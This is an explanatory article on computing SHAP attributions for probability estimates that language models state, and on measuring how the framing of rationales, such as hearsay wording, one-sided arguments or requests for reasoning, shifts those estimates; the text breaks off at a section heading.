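# Explaining language-model probability estimates with SHAP, and how rationale framing moves them

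## What a SHAP value says about a model's probability estimate

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that explain a model's output by dividing it among the features of the input. Researchers developed it for conventional prediction models, such as those that estimate a borrower's risk of default from a row of figures. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, now produce similar estimates from questions in ordinary words. When a user asks for the chance that a bill passes by December, the model returns a number, often with a few sentences of reasons. SHAP can divide that number among parts of the question, such as the deadline and the reported vote count. The division also depends on how the prompt asks for reasons or supplies them, because this can change the number.

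### A forecasting question and its answer

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. An event such as "Who will win the 2025-26 NBA Championship?" consists of yes-or-no propositions, such as "The Boston Celtics will win." For each proposition, the model returns a probability between 0 and 1 and a short rationale. The researchers log both but score only the probability.

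Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models a typical prompt. It contains the event's title, category and closing time, the possible outcomes and an excerpt from the rules that settle the bet. It asks for a rationale of two or three sentences and then for the probabilities. A language model generates text from left to right, and each new word depends on the words before it, so the rationale is part of the input when the model generates the probabilities.

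*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) asks models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other context. It also gives a good reason to work with probabilities. Two models that answer 0.55 and 0.95 both predict "yes", but with very different confidence, and explaining only the "yes" would leave out that difference.

A model's probability estimate is the number it states for the chance of an event. Language models also assign a probability at each step to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of the token "60" after the words "my forecast is" concerns only the next piece of text, so it can be high or low whatever the model's estimate for the event is. The SHAP values here explain the stated number. A rationale is any text that gives reasons for that number, whether the model wrote the text or the prompt supplied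 it.

### One estimate, or the differences among many

A local attribution identifies which parts of a question moved the model's estimate for that question. Someone with a thousand forecasts may instead want a global attribution, which identifies the question attributes that explain why some estimates are high and others low. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), an early paper on SHAP for models built from decision trees, makes the same distinction between importance for one prediction and importance over a whole dataset.

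A global explanation is usually built from local ones. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) computes an explanation for every sample in a dataset and then combines them. The most common way to combine them is the mean absolute SHAP value, which averages the local values without their signs so that opposite effects don't cancel. Suppose the deadline contributes −15, +12 and −3 percentage points on three questions. The plain mean is −2, which makes the deadline look negligible, while the mean absolute value is 10. However, a ranking by mean absolute value doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate.

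*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses SHAP both to rank the ten strongest features on each test set, by mean absolute SHAP value, and to explain single predictions, such as a confident verdict that an Amazon review is helpful. In that paper, language models write the features and a separate conventional model makes the predictions. When a language model makes the forecasts itself, researchers often get the global ranking from a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to predict the language model's estimates from question features.

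A global ranking of features depends on the set of questions used to compute it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, illustrate the reason with a small linear model, f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, where both inputs average zero. For x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the contributions are +1 and −1, equal in size although the coefficients differ. Each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so a feature with the same value in every question gets a global score of zero. In a set of only election questions, "is about an election" explains none of the differences between estimates, even if it would strongly affect them in a mixed set.

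### Dividing a change between two features

In this invented example, an analyst asks a language model how likely an opposition leader is to become prime minister. The question can include two features, a report that her party leads the polls and a deadline five weeks away. The analyst asks it with both features, with each one alone, and with neither.

| Features in the question | Estimate | Log-odds |
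|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | −0.41 |
| Poll lead only | 70% | +0.85 |
| Near deadline only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both | 60% | +0.41 |

The poll lead and the deadline together raise the estimate from 40% to 60%. The poll lead's contribution depends on which feature is added first. It raises the estimate by 30 points (from 40% to 70%) if it is added first, and by 40 points (from 20% to 60%) if it is added after the deadline. There is no reason to prefer either order, so its Shapley value is the average, +35 points. The deadline lowers the estimate by 20 points if it is added first and by 10 if it is added after the poll lead, so its Shapley value is −15 points. The two values sum to the 20-point change.

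Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the same shares in a way that shows what the averaging does. On its own, the poll lead adds 30 points and the deadline subtracts 20, for a total of +10, but the actual change is +20. The missing 10 points are an interaction, an effect that neither feature produces alone. The Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature here gets five points, which again gives +35 and −15. A reader cannot recover the interaction from the two shares alone.

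For any number of features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n features, S is a coalition (the subset of features present in one query), v(S) is the model's estimate for that coalition, and φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i. The bracket holds the change in the estimate when feature i joins S. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, a feature's effect has weight 1/3 when it enters first, 1/3 when it enters last, and 1/6 in each of the two cases where it enters second. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its average marginal effect on the output over all orders in which the features can be added.

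Four properties single out this formula.

- Efficiency: the values sum to the estimate with all features minus the estimate with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the estimate gets zero.
- Linearity: if one output is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

Shapley values are linear, so if an analyst averages the percentages that a model returns under two prompts, the Shapley values of the averaged estimate are the averages of the two sets of values.

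A simpler method is to remove one feature at a time from the full question, but the resulting shares may not add up to the real change in the estimate. In the example, removing the poll lead lowers the estimate by 40 points and removing the deadline raises it by 10, so the shares would be +40 and −10, which add up to 30, more than the real change. The method can also miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko take a model whose output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, removing either changes nothing, so both get zero credit for the output they produce. If the inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the model's average output is 3/4, and the Shapley formula gives each input 1/8, half the difference between 1 and that average. Two news reports of the same resignation could be redundant in the same way in a forecasting question.

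Efficiency follows from arithmetic if each coalition has one fixed number. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question may return 60% on one call and 65% on the next. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, prove that the sum of the shares can differ from the total when each use of a coalition's number is a fresh draw, because the number added no longer cancels the number subtracted. Storing one answer per coalition and reusing it restores efficiency, but each stored answer is still a single draw, so the shares are no more stable.

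Everything in the table also depends on the baseline, meaning whether an absent feature is deleted or replaced with the word "unknown" or a typical value. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which applies Shapley values to pieces of price information in a prompt, makes the choice of baseline depend on the question under study.

### Where the formula comes from

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He studied what a player should expect from taking part in a cooperative game, and deduced the value from three axioms. Sobolev's Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry, *Shapley value*, lists them as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. In that version, the efficiency axiom also assigns zero to players who add nothing. Later authors count four axioms because they treat this null-player condition as a separate one.

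*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a textbook chapter, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing Shapley values to machine learning, in papers from 2010 onwards. They treated the features as players in a game and the model's prediction as the payoff.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a base value plus one term per feature. They then proved that, once the analyst has chosen how to represent absent features, only Shapley values give a method of this form three properties they wanted: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy, another name for efficiency, means that the base value and the terms add up to the output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if the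 model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee's base value is the model's average prediction when no feature is known. In the example, the base value is instead the 40% answer to the stripped question.

A value of +35 means that the poll lead raised the model's estimate by 35 points on average over the two orders. The calculation doesn't use the outcome of the event, so the value doesn't show whether poll leads actually help opposition leaders into office. Shapley values can be computed just as well for a forecaster that is badly mistaken.

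### The same shares in log-odds

A rise from 50% to 51% and a rise from 98% to 99% are both one percentage point, but the second halves the chance that the event doesn't happen. The log-odds of a probability p, defined as ln(p/(1−p)), reflect this difference. They increase by 0.04 from 50% to 51% and by 0.70 from 98% to 99%. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below.

The same calculation can be done with the log-odds in the last column of the table instead of the percentages. The poll lead adds 1.25 when it comes first and 1.79 when it comes after the deadline, for an average of +1.52. The deadline subtracts 0.98 when it comes first and 0.44 when it comes after the poll lead, for an average of −0.71. The two averages sum to 0.81, the difference between the log-odds of 60% and those of 40%. Exponentiating a log-odds value gives a multiplier on the odds, so the poll lead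 multiplies the odds by about 4.6 and the deadline roughly halves them.

The same increase in log-odds raises a probability by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Adding 1.52 to the log-odds raises a probability of 40% to about 75%, but raises one of 90% to just under 98%. An analyst who works in log-odds therefore has to add up the SHAP values before converting back to a percentage.

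Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, use log-odds for probabilities that a language model states. To calculate the value for a patient's age of 79, they ask the model for the risk of stroke in two people who share certain other facts, such as hypertension and a body mass index of 22.3, but only one of whom has a stated age. They take the difference between the log-odds of the two answers and average it over different sets of other facts. In their illustration, the values for all the facts add up to a probability of 0.61. They present this sum as a new estimate because, they argue, additivity does not carry over easily to a model that expresses its estimates in generated text. That reason seems slightly off, since the formula only needs one number for each set of facts (a coalition), whatever the source. The sum goes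 wrong because the model can give different numbers for the same coalition in different queries.

In the two-feature example, the poll lead has the larger SHAP value on both scales, but the two scales can rank features differently. A feature that moves one estimate from 50% to 65% counts for 15 percentage points and 0.62 in log-odds, while a feature that moves another from 4% to 1% counts for 3 points and 1.42 in log-odds. A global ranking over many unlikely events can therefore change with the scale, so it is best to choose the scale before seeing the results. Percentage points are easier to explain and probably work well for mid-range estimates. Log-odds seem better for rare events, but an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds and needs some adjustment.

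### Rationale framing

All four answers in the table came from one prompt. Rationale framing is how a prompt requests or supplies reasons. The prompt may ask for no reasons, or for reasons before or after the estimate. It may also supply a text that argues one side or both, and present that text as fact or as hearsay.

Prompts in actual use vary along these lines. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes one prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning before the forecast and another that asks how often similar events happened in the past. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), asking for a one-sentence explanation of a risky choice changed the behaviour of most conversational models, while more than half of the reasoning models stayed stable. Supplying reasons can also have an effect. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments for an answer raised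 many of the plausibility ratings that language models gave it, and arguments against it lowered them by a large margin. A probability estimate is open to the same influence, since risky choices and plausibility ratings, though not forecasts, are also judgements that a model produces on request.

An attribution explains the output under one prompt, so a framing that changes the output can change the attribution. To continue the invented example, suppose the prompt now asks the model to give the strongest reasons against the event before it gives a probability. The four answers become 35% with neither feature, 55% with the poll lead, 15% with the deadline and 30% with both. The poll lead's share falls to +17.5 points and the deadline's grows to −22.5. The deadline now ranks first by absolute value, although the question's content is the same.

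A framing's effect on the shares depends on how it changes each of the four original answers. If it lowered all four by 10 points, the percentage-point shares would stay at +35 and −15, but the log-odds shares would change to +1.73 and −0.88. A framing can also change the shares without changing the estimate for the full question. If the answers became 50%, 60%, 50% and 60%, in the order of the table, that estimate would still be 60%, but the poll lead's share would be +10 points and the deadline's would be zero.

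A probability estimate that stays stable when the prompt is reworded is weak evidence that its SHAP values are stable, and a stable average score is even weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues tested three rewordings of their forecasting prompt on 100 events. GPT-5's Brier score, the mean squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes, stayed between 0.159 and 0.165, and they concluded that the models are generally robust to such changes. That seems fair as a claim about accuracy. But estimates on single questions can move in opposite directions while the average barely changes, and the test did not include questions with features removed, which supply most of the estimates used to calculate a Shapley value.

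## Measuring how far rationale framing moves the estimate

An analyst measures a framing effect by asking a model the same question twice with the same facts, changing only how the prompt requests or supplies reasons. The shift is the difference between the two estimates. Because answers to the same prompt vary, the analyst runs each version several times and compares the shift with the spread among the repeats.

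Suppose three calls with the original prompt about the opposition leader return 58%, 60% and 62%, and three calls with the prompt that first asks for the strongest reasons against the event return 27%, 30% and 33%. The average falls by 30 points, while calls with the same prompt differ by 6 points at most. If the calls had instead returned 35%, 60% and 85% with the original prompt and 5%, 20% and 65% with the other, the averages would still be 60% and 30%, but the 30-point shift could easily be due to chance.

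For a set of questions, the shift on question i is

$$d_i = \bar p_{i,B} - \bar p_{i,A}$$

where each term on the right is the average of the repeated estimates under one framing. The mean of dᵢ shows whether the framing pushes estimates in one direction. The mean of |dᵢ| shows how far they move in either direction. Repeat noise alone makes |dᵢ| positive, so it needs a comparison figure. An analyst can get one by splitting calls with a single prompt into two batches of the usual size and computing the same quantity between them.

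The noise varies widely between models. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, repeated part of an experiment on probability estimates and compared the two answers to each prompt. The answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B, both small open models, but only 2.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A five-point shift on a single question is unremarkable for Qwen3-8B but fairly unusual for GPT-6.1 Sol.

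Missing answers can also distort the comparison. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, one of 38 prompts told the models not to forecast if they believed they couldn't. That prompt left 238 usable comparisons, compared with about 390 for most of the others. If a framing makes a model skip the hard questions, the model's average estimate changes even when no single estimate does, so the comparison should include only questions the model answered under both framings.

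The analyst can ask the model for a rationale, ask for a one-sided rationale, supply a finished one, or change only who a supplied reason is attributed to. When the model writes the rationale, its reasons can differ from call to call, which adds to the spread of the estimates. A supplied text stays the same, so the analyst knows exactly what changed. Most of the clean evidence concerns supplied texts and general requests for reasoning, while matched one-sided requests are rarer. For example, the 38 forecasting prompts include one that asks for pros and cons, but no pair in which one asks only for pros and the other only for cons.

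### Arguments for and against an answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* tests supplied rationales on 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. The researchers kept two answers to each question, the official one and a randomly chosen wrong one. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one argument that it was plausible and one that it was implausible. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" is that it is private and quiet, and the argument against is that many people share a bedroom.

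People and 17 language models rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). They did so with no argument, with the argument for, with the argument against, and with both. The average changes from the rating without an argument were:

| Raters and questions | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, social | +0.10 | −0.94 | −0.35 |
| People, general | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.41 |
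| OpenAI models, social | +0.57 | −1.22 | −0.22 |
| OpenAI models, general | +0.64 | −1.25 | −0.15 |
| Other models, social | +0.62 | −0.77 | −0.05 |
| Other models, general | +0.61 | −0.84 | −0.03 |

Arguments against an answer moved ratings more than arguments for it in every row, but these averages depend on how much room the ratings had to move. On the social questions, an argument for the answer raised the OpenAI models' ratings of wrong answers by 0.88 and of official answers, which started near 4, by only 0.26. An argument against the answer lowered ratings of official answers by 1.70 and of wrong ones by 0.74. The negative arguments still seem to have been stronger when the researchers accounted for starting points by regressing the change in rating on the type of argument and the initial rating. For an answer that starts at 3, the middle of the scale, their coefficients imply that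 an argument for it raises the OpenAI models' rating by 0.5 to 0.7 and an argument against it lowers the rating by 1.1 to 1.4.

The small changes in the last column are misleading. The −0.03 for the other models on general questions is the average of −0.36 for official answers and +0.30 for wrong ones. Seeing both sides moved ratings towards the middle of the scale, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

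Oddly, arguments for official answers lowered people's ratings of those answers, by 0.26 on social questions and 0.44 on general ones. The researchers suggest that arguing that an obvious answer is "plausible" undersells it. That may be right, but the human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so a difference between the two groups of raters could also have contributed. Comparing the ratings after the two opposite arguments avoids this problem. The gap is about 1.0 point for people on social questions and 0.8 on general ones, against 1.8 to 1.9 for the OpenAI models and about 1.4 for the others. By this measure, the arguments moved the models clearly more than the people. The researchers suspect that the OpenAI models favoured text written by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

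The paper also reports a strong anchoring effect, meaning that the initial rating holds the later one in place, based on regression coefficients on the initial rating of between −0.23 and −0.65. The researchers take these to mean that ratings change less when the initial rating is higher, which seems to be a misreading. With a coefficient of −0.5, an answer that starts one point higher than another rises by half a point less, or falls by half a point more, and so ends half a point higher. A coefficient of zero would mean that the whole initial difference remained, which would be complete anchoring, and −1 would mean that none of it did. The reported values therefore imply that between 35% and 77% of the initial differences remained. The paper also concludes that anchoring was stronger for wrong answers because most of their coefficients are more negative, but under this interpretation, more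 negative coefficients indicate weaker anchoring.

Noise pushes the same coefficient towards −1. If a model's initial rating happens to be too high, the later change will tend to be too low, even if the argument has no effect. To test whether confident estimates resist framing, an analyst should use one batch of calls to find the starting estimate and a separate batch to compute the shift. That was impossible here because each model gave only one rating per answer and condition (200 answers × 4 conditions × 17 models = 13,600 ratings).

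### The same claim as knowledge and as hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* keeps the supplied claim the same and changes its attribution. Each item has an image caption, a statement about the scene, and an extra sentence that a person wrote to make the statement either more or less likely. Jhang asked for the probability of the statement before and after the extra sentence, in separate calls. Some prompts introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and others with "Someone said that".

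The main measure is directional movement, which is positive when the estimate moves the way the extra sentence should push it. For one caption and statement, let p₀ be the initial estimate, p₊ the estimate after the supporting sentence and p₋ the estimate after the opposing one. Then

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_+ - p_0) + (p_0 - p_-)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_+ - p_-)$$

Directional movement, s, is the average of the rise in the estimate after supporting sentences and the fall after opposing ones. Both are measured from the same initial estimate, which cancels in the average, so its noise does not affect s. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, raised its estimates by 25.9 points after supporting sentences and lowered them by 24.7 after opposing ones, which gives an s of 25.3 points.

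Jhang tested 15 configurations (a model with particular settings and a particular means of access) on 120 or 240 caption-statement pairs each. With the "learned" wording, directional movement was between 16.1 and 28.9 points. The "someone said" wording reduced it by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Movement when "learned" (points) | Reduction when "someone said" (points) | Reduction as a share |
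|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5% |

The two exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, whose reduction could be chance, and Qwen3.5-4B, which moved slightly more after hearsay. Most of these effects were modest, and only six of the 15 configurations reached the 5 points that Jhang had set before the main run as the smallest effect of interest. After a correction for multiple tests, only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was clearly above that threshold. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same reduction at low and high reasoning effort.

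An effect of a few points is hard to detect in a small sample. For Qwen3-8B on Jhang's own machine, the reduction was 2.0 points over 240 pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6. Over 120 of those pairs, it was 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 3.9. When the same model ran on a commercial server, the reduction over the same 120 pairs was 3.8 points. An analyst with 30 questions would be very unlikely to detect an effect of this size in a model as noisy as Qwen3-8B.

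How much hearsay framing shrank the updates depended on the model and on whether the sentence was supporting or opposing. OLMo-2-7B raised its estimates by 14.4 points after a supporting sentence that it had "learned" and by only 4.7 after the same sentence as hearsay, while its response to opposing sentences stayed at about −26 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, most of the reduction was in the response to opposing sentences, where the average change went from −24.7 to −16.5 points. Jhang noticed these differences after seeing the results, so they are suggestive at best.

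Some estimates moved the wrong way. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of reversals rose from 7.9% with the "learned" wording to 12.5% with hearsay, and it also rose in the six other configurations for which Jhang reports both figures. One caption described two college football players in a game, and the opposing sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% with the "learned" wording but raised it to 100% with "someone said".

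### Requests for reasons and for several estimates

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests the effect of asking for a rationale. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini answered 150 prompts twice, once with only a number and once with two to four sentences of reasoning before the number. The reasoning lowered the average estimate by 2.4 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 for GPT-4.1 mini. It also reduced the share of extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%) from 13% to 9% for GPT-4o mini and from 18% to 11% for GPT-4.1 mini. Its effect on the response to evidence differed between the models. Averaged over the two wordings, directional movement fell from 21.6 to 19.7 points for GPT-4o mini and rose from 20.5 to 21.2 for GPT-4.1 mini.

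Extreme answers are a problem for this kind of measurement, because an estimate of 100% can't rise when the prompt supplies a further reason for the event. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates, each weighted by the likelihood the model gave it, and took their weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points, but it often made the model less responsive to the evidence. Directional movement changed by between −13.7 points (for OLMo-2-7B, from 20.0 to 6.3) and +0.5 points.

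Part of the loss came from how Jhang combined the five numbers. For gpt-oss-120b, the weighted average reduced directional movement by 2.3 points compared with a single estimate, and a plain average reduced it by 5.9. The estimate with the highest weight moved 1.7 points more than the single estimate did, though that gain could be due to chance. The same ordering appeared in 14 of the 15 configurations. An analyst who asks for several estimates to get a smoother number should check that the number still changes with the question's content.

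None of these items has a correct probability, so they can't show whether a format makes estimates better. A second paper, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), includes problems that do have one. One type of problem describes two groups, gives either their success rates or the equivalent failure rates, and asks for the overall chance of success. If 60% of people are in a group with a 50% success rate and the rest are in a group with a 40% success rate, the answer is 46%. The answer is the same if the prompt instead gives failure rates of 50% and 60%, so any difference between a model's answers to the two versions is an error.

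The paper compares four response formats on these problems, and on others that require the model to update a probability by Bayes' rule. The figures are averages over four models, in percentage points:

| Response format | Gap between the two wordings | Error on the group problems | Error on the Bayes problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.22 | 7.89 | 5.05 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
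| Five estimates | 0.16 | 0.08 | 7.75 |
| Five estimates with weights | 4.04 | 2.13 | 10.51 |

Step-by-step arithmetic removed the framing effect, probably because the two versions become the same problem once a model converts failure rates to success rates. This may not hold for forecasting questions, where no such calculation exists. Asking for five estimates reduced the gap on the group problems but increased the error on the Bayes problems, and asking for weights made both worse. When Jhang averaged the estimates in the same responses with and without the weights, the errors differed by less than 0.1 points, so the harm seems to come from asking for the weights rather than from using them.

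Asking for reasoning can also widen the gap between the two wordings. In an exploratory part of the study, models had to write down a starting probability, then the effect of the evidence, then a final estimate. On unusual response scales, such as 0 to 13, this increased the gap from 13.1 to 32.6 points for GPT-4o mini and from 6.9 to 18.4 for Gemma 4 26B. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, an Nvidia model, it reduced the gap from 21.9 to 11.4. These figures rest on only a dozen pairs of problems per model and format, but they are a good reason to report the exact wording of a rationale request, since prompts that make a model reason first can have opposite effects.

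### What average accuracy hides

Forecasting studies have mostly tested whether a prompt makes forecasts more accurate, but average scores can stay the same when individual estimates move in opposite directions. If two events both happen, changing their forecasts from 60% and 80% to 80% and 60% leaves the average Brier score unchanged, although each estimate moves by 20 percentage points.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* mainly reports averages of this kind. Four models answered 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts added an instruction, such as to reason step by step or to simulate a debate. In the main analysis, only two prompts changed accuracy significantly, and both made it worse, including one that asked for Bayesian reasoning. A simpler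 analysis found small gains from three prompts, two of which asked about the frequency of similar events, but the main analysis did not confirm these gains.

The paper also gives the standard deviation of the changes in Brier score, and this puts a lower limit on how far the estimates moved. Let p be the estimate under the control prompt, q the estimate under another prompt, and o the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The change in the Brier score is

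$$(q-o)^2 - (p-o)^2 = (q-p)(q+p-2o)$$

The last factor always lies between −2 and 2. The estimate must therefore have moved by at least half the change in its score, and the same holds for root-mean-square values over many questions. Applied to the published figures, this gives:

| Prompt | Mean change in Brier score | Standard deviation of the change | Minimum root-mean-square shift |
|---|---|---|---|
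| Pros and cons | −0.014 | 0.111 | 5.6 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | −0.016 | 0.128 | 6.4 points |
| Simulated debate | −0.008 | 0.147 | 7.4 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 | 0.172 | 8.7 points |

The true shifts were probably larger, perhaps nearly double, because many of the forecasts were near 50%, where the last factor is close to 1 or −1. The simulated debate is the clearest case, moving a typical estimate by at least seven points while barely changing the average forecast (46.2%, against 45.3% for the control) or the average accuracy.

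Some of that movement may be random variation between calls. The researchers made one call per question, model and prompt at temperature 0, a setting that reduces random variation but may not remove all of it. Without repeated calls to the control prompt, they cannot tell how much of the seven points is due to the debate.

Prompts can also change the average forecast and how far forecasts are from 50%. Step-by-step reasoning made forecasts more decisive, with an average distance from 50% of 17.2 points, against 13.4 for the control. A follow-up study combined several instructions in one prompt and included prompts from earlier research. A combination of two prompts about the frequency of similar events produced an average forecast of 38.4%, with about the same accuracy as the control. A prompt written by experienced forecasters, which asks for odds under several conditions, produced an average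 of 50% on the same questions. It was the only prompt in the follow-up that changed accuracy significantly in the main analysis, and it made accuracy worse.

### When the estimate ought to move

A shift is clearly an error when the two prompts contain the same information, as in the group problems with success and failure rates. It is also an error when the added content is irrelevant to the answer. In the multi-estimate study, Jhang showed models a number before asking them to estimate a quantity, and described the number as either the output of a random generator or a figure from a reliable source. On a scale where 0 means the number has no effect on the estimate and 1 means the estimate moves in full proportion to it, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 for the random number and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. In another experiment, which asked for the probability that one of two options was better for a person,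 the estimates moved roughly as a sensible forecaster's would. A recommendation from an independent adviser moved them by more than five points in every configuration, while a label marking an option as the current choice, described in the prompt as randomly assigned, mostly had small effects.

A model should change its estimate when the prompt adds a relevant fact, such as the collapse of the governing coalition. It is best to treat such a fact as a question feature, so that it gets its own SHAP value, and to reserve the word "framing" for changes that add no information about the event.

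Hearsay is harder to classify, because the right response depends on how far to trust the speaker. Let H be the event in question, U the supplied claim and R the fact that someone reported it. If the report matters to H only because it makes U more or less likely, then

$$P(H|R) - P(H) = [P(U|R) - P(U)]\,[P(H|U) - P(H|\text{not } U)]$$

When the model knows that U is true, the same equation holds with 1 in place of P(U|R). The movement after hearsay, as a fraction of the movement after knowledge, is therefore

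$$\frac{P(U|R) - P(U)}{1 - P(U)}$$

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the fraction is about 0.79 on average. If the typical claim had a 10% chance of being true beforehand, the model was treating an unnamed person's word as about 81% reliable. This is a rough conversion from an average, but the figure isn't absurd. Nobody can say what the correct figure would be, and Jhang makes no claim about the right size of an update, since the items record only its direction. A reduction of a few points under the hearsay wording is therefore not an error in itself, and for some claims a larger reduction would be better.

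Under the equation, hearsay can move an estimate in the opposite direction from knowledge only if the report makes the claim less likely. The claim that college football players are ten years old is almost impossible to begin with, so a report of it can hardly make it less likely. Gemma's jump from 80% to 100% looks like an error or, since each figure came from one call, noise. Jhang describes the 100% answer as a dismissal of the hearsay, but a model that dismissed the report would have stayed at 80%.

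*Arguments that Alter Minds* treats its rationales as adding no new evidence in principle, because they only point to circumstances that might hold. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model reads the argument for an answer or the argument against it. The toss has no bearing on the answer, so a rater who had already considered everything in both arguments would give the same rating either way. By that standard, the gap of 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale for the OpenAI models is large. But real raters overlook things, and one who had forgotten that many people share a bedroom would have a good reason to lower the rating after reading the argument. The gap therefore combines the influence of one-sided text with the effect of useful reminders, and the experiment can't separate them.

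Forecasting questions can help show whether a rationale gives the model useful reminders or shifts its estimates at random, because the outcomes eventually become known. Useful reminders should on average move the estimates closer to the outcomes, while random shifts should worsen the mean Brier score by the average squared shift. For the simulated debate, random shifts of the minimum size would have worsened the score by about 0.005. The score instead improved by 0.008, but the standard error was about 0.007, so the improvement could be chance and the debate's effect could still be mostly random. With that much variation, reliably distinguishing the two explanations would take roughly a thousand independent questions.

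## Choosing the features and what counts as removing one

A SHAP calculation needs a list of features and a rule for what input the model gets when one is absent. The analyst chooses both before querying the model, and a different choice can change the attributions even if the model and question stay the same.

### Tokens, sentences and meaningful units

The smallest features an analyst can use are tokens. Choosing them takes no judgement, because the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) has already defined them, but many tokens mean little alone. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial for an open-source library of explanation methods, uses a sentence about Dave, who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. The tokenizer can split "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and a score for "m" alone is of little use. Whole words can also be too small, since removing "Palm" leaves a city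 called "Coast".

Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, argue in detail for larger units. Their method, FeatureSHAP, explains the code and code summaries that a model writes. GPT-4.1 mini first divides a plain-language programming request into meaningful sections, such as the task description or a rule about upper and lower case. It is not allowed to rephrase anything, and the researchers check that the sections, joined in order, reproduce the original exactly. Programmers think about requests in units like these. If the rule about upper and lower case gets a score near zero, they know the model either ignored it or would have followed it anyway.

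Larger units also make the calculation feasible. A prompt of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ coalitions, but the same prompt divided into eight sections has 256.

To test FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, and kept only the cases in which the model's output did not change. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence between 1% and 5% of the total credit on average, while random scoring gave it 16% to 19%. This check is useful but easy to pass, because the selection guarantees that the sentence has no effect when it is added last, and that is one of the cases a Shapley value averages. The researchers also asked 37 people with software or machine-learning backgrounds to rate six FeatureSHAP explanations. Neither study compared sections with tokens, so the case for larger units rests mainly on their being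 easier to read and requiring less computation. Both arguments seem strong, and they apply equally to forecasting questions.

Sentences are a reasonable compromise, since a program can find them easily and the text usually stays grammatical when one is removed. But a sentence can contain two facts, as in "Her party leads the polls with five weeks to go". In the example of the opposition leader, treating that sentence as one feature would give it +20 points, hiding that the poll lead is worth +35 and the deadline −15. For forecasting questions, the best unit is probably a fact that could have been different, such as the deadline or the poll result, however many words it takes.

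### Overlap and completeness

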